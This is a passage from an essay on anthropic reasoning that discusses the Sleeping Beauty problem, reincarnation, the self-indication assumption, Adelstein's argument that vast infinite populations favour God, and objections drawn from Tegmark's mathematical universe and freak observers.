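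Jäger nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion by another route. In his story, God creates a universe with no beginning or end and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Beauty lives in exactly one century, and if it lands tails, she lives in infinitely many, remembering nothing from one life to the next. Anyone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 in the original Sleeping Beauty case should reason the same way here, because it shouldn't matter to Beauty's beliefs about the coin whether the experimenters sedate her between wakings or kill and reincarnate her. If tails gave her nine lives, the probability of heads would be 1 in 10, and if it gave her 999, the probability would be 1 in 1,000. As the number of lives grows without limit, the probability falls to zero, so Beauty should be certain that she will live again.

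Jäger then explains why this probably doesn't apply to us. Tails gives Beauty extra lives in a universe that would otherwise contain only one. In our universe, the number of conscious bodies seems to depend on physics and biology, and reincarnation would affect only whether those bodies belonged to the same people or different ones. To match our universe, the puzzle would need a twin with Beauty's memories who wakes on Tuesday if the coin lands heads. There would then be two wakings either way, and the probability of heads would return to 1/2. The difference is clearly relevant, because the extra waking is what supported 1/3. Jäger mentions one exception. If there were only finitely many souls, reincarnation would make more lives possible, and our existence would be evidence for it.

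### From self-indication to God

Adelstein takes SIA much further in a blog post, *We Finally Published the Paper on the Anthropic Argument For God's Existence*. SIA favours infinite populations over finite ones, and some infinities are larger than others. Mathematicians call two infinite collections the same size if their members can be paired off. The whole numbers can't be paired off with the points on a line, so there are more points than whole numbers. There are even more ways to mark each point as filled or empty.

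Adelstein argues that there are at least as many possible people as ways of marking the points, since the points in a person's hand could be arranged in any of those ways. SIA then favours theories on which as many people exist as possible. He says that standard multiverse theories provide only the smallest infinity of people, whereas God would have a reason to create as many as he could, because creating people is good. He concludes that our existence is strong evidence for God.

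*A Presumptuous Path to Theism, Modal Realism, or Axiarchism*, the published paper he wrote with Amos Wollen, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It argues that people who accept SIA should believe in a huge infinity of people, and should therefore be drawn towards some exotic view of reality, but it doesn't argue for SIA itself. The three views it offers are theism, modal realism (on which every possible world exists as concretely as ours) and axiarchism (on which a limitless force makes good things happen).

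The blogger Eneasz Brodski accused Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, of claiming that the existence of infinitely many people is infinitely strong evidence for God. Adelstein denies this in *Eneasz Brodski Makes Silly Mistakes*. He says SIA provides evidence that a huge infinity of people exists, and that their existence is very strong but not infinitely strong evidence for God. The second step depends on what else could produce so many people.

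We can test that step by replacing God with a mindless machine that produces as many people as possible. Suppose someone initially gives God a probability of 10 percent, the machine 1 percent and ordinary physics 89 percent, and that only God or the machine would produce the largest possible population. Under SIA, the probability of ordinary physics drops to zero, while God rises to 91 percent and the machine to 9 percent. God remains ten times as probable as the machine. A cruel god who created as many people as possible to make them miserable would gain by the same factor. A believer can reply that these rivals deserve very low priors, but that requires a separate argument, since the number of people doesn't favour God over any of them.

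Scott Alexander's *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* proposes a less contrived rival. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that all possible mathematical objects exist and that our universe is one of them. If he is right, there may be as many people as there could possibly be, even though no one created them. In a comment reprinted in Alexander's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, the philosopher Nevin Climenhaga objects that most observers would then be freak observers, brains that form by chance. Adelstein has a similar worry about modal realism. If infinitely many worlds match ours until one second from now and then fall into chaos, it is hard to see why we should expect ours to carry on as usual.

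Both objections compare how common different observers are within an infinite population, and SIA is also hard to apply to such comparisons. In *Breaking The Fourth Wall*, Adelstein describes a conversation with Aron, a fellow theist who finds SIA very plausible in finite cases but thinks it fails in infinite ones. Someone who agrees with Aron can restrict SIA to finite populations, which blocks the argument for God at its first step. The reason for the restriction is unrelated to God. It is that SIA has trouble with infinite worlds that differ only in how common red jackets are. However, a rule that covers only finite populations can't be used to determine whether one's existence is evidence that the universe is infinite.
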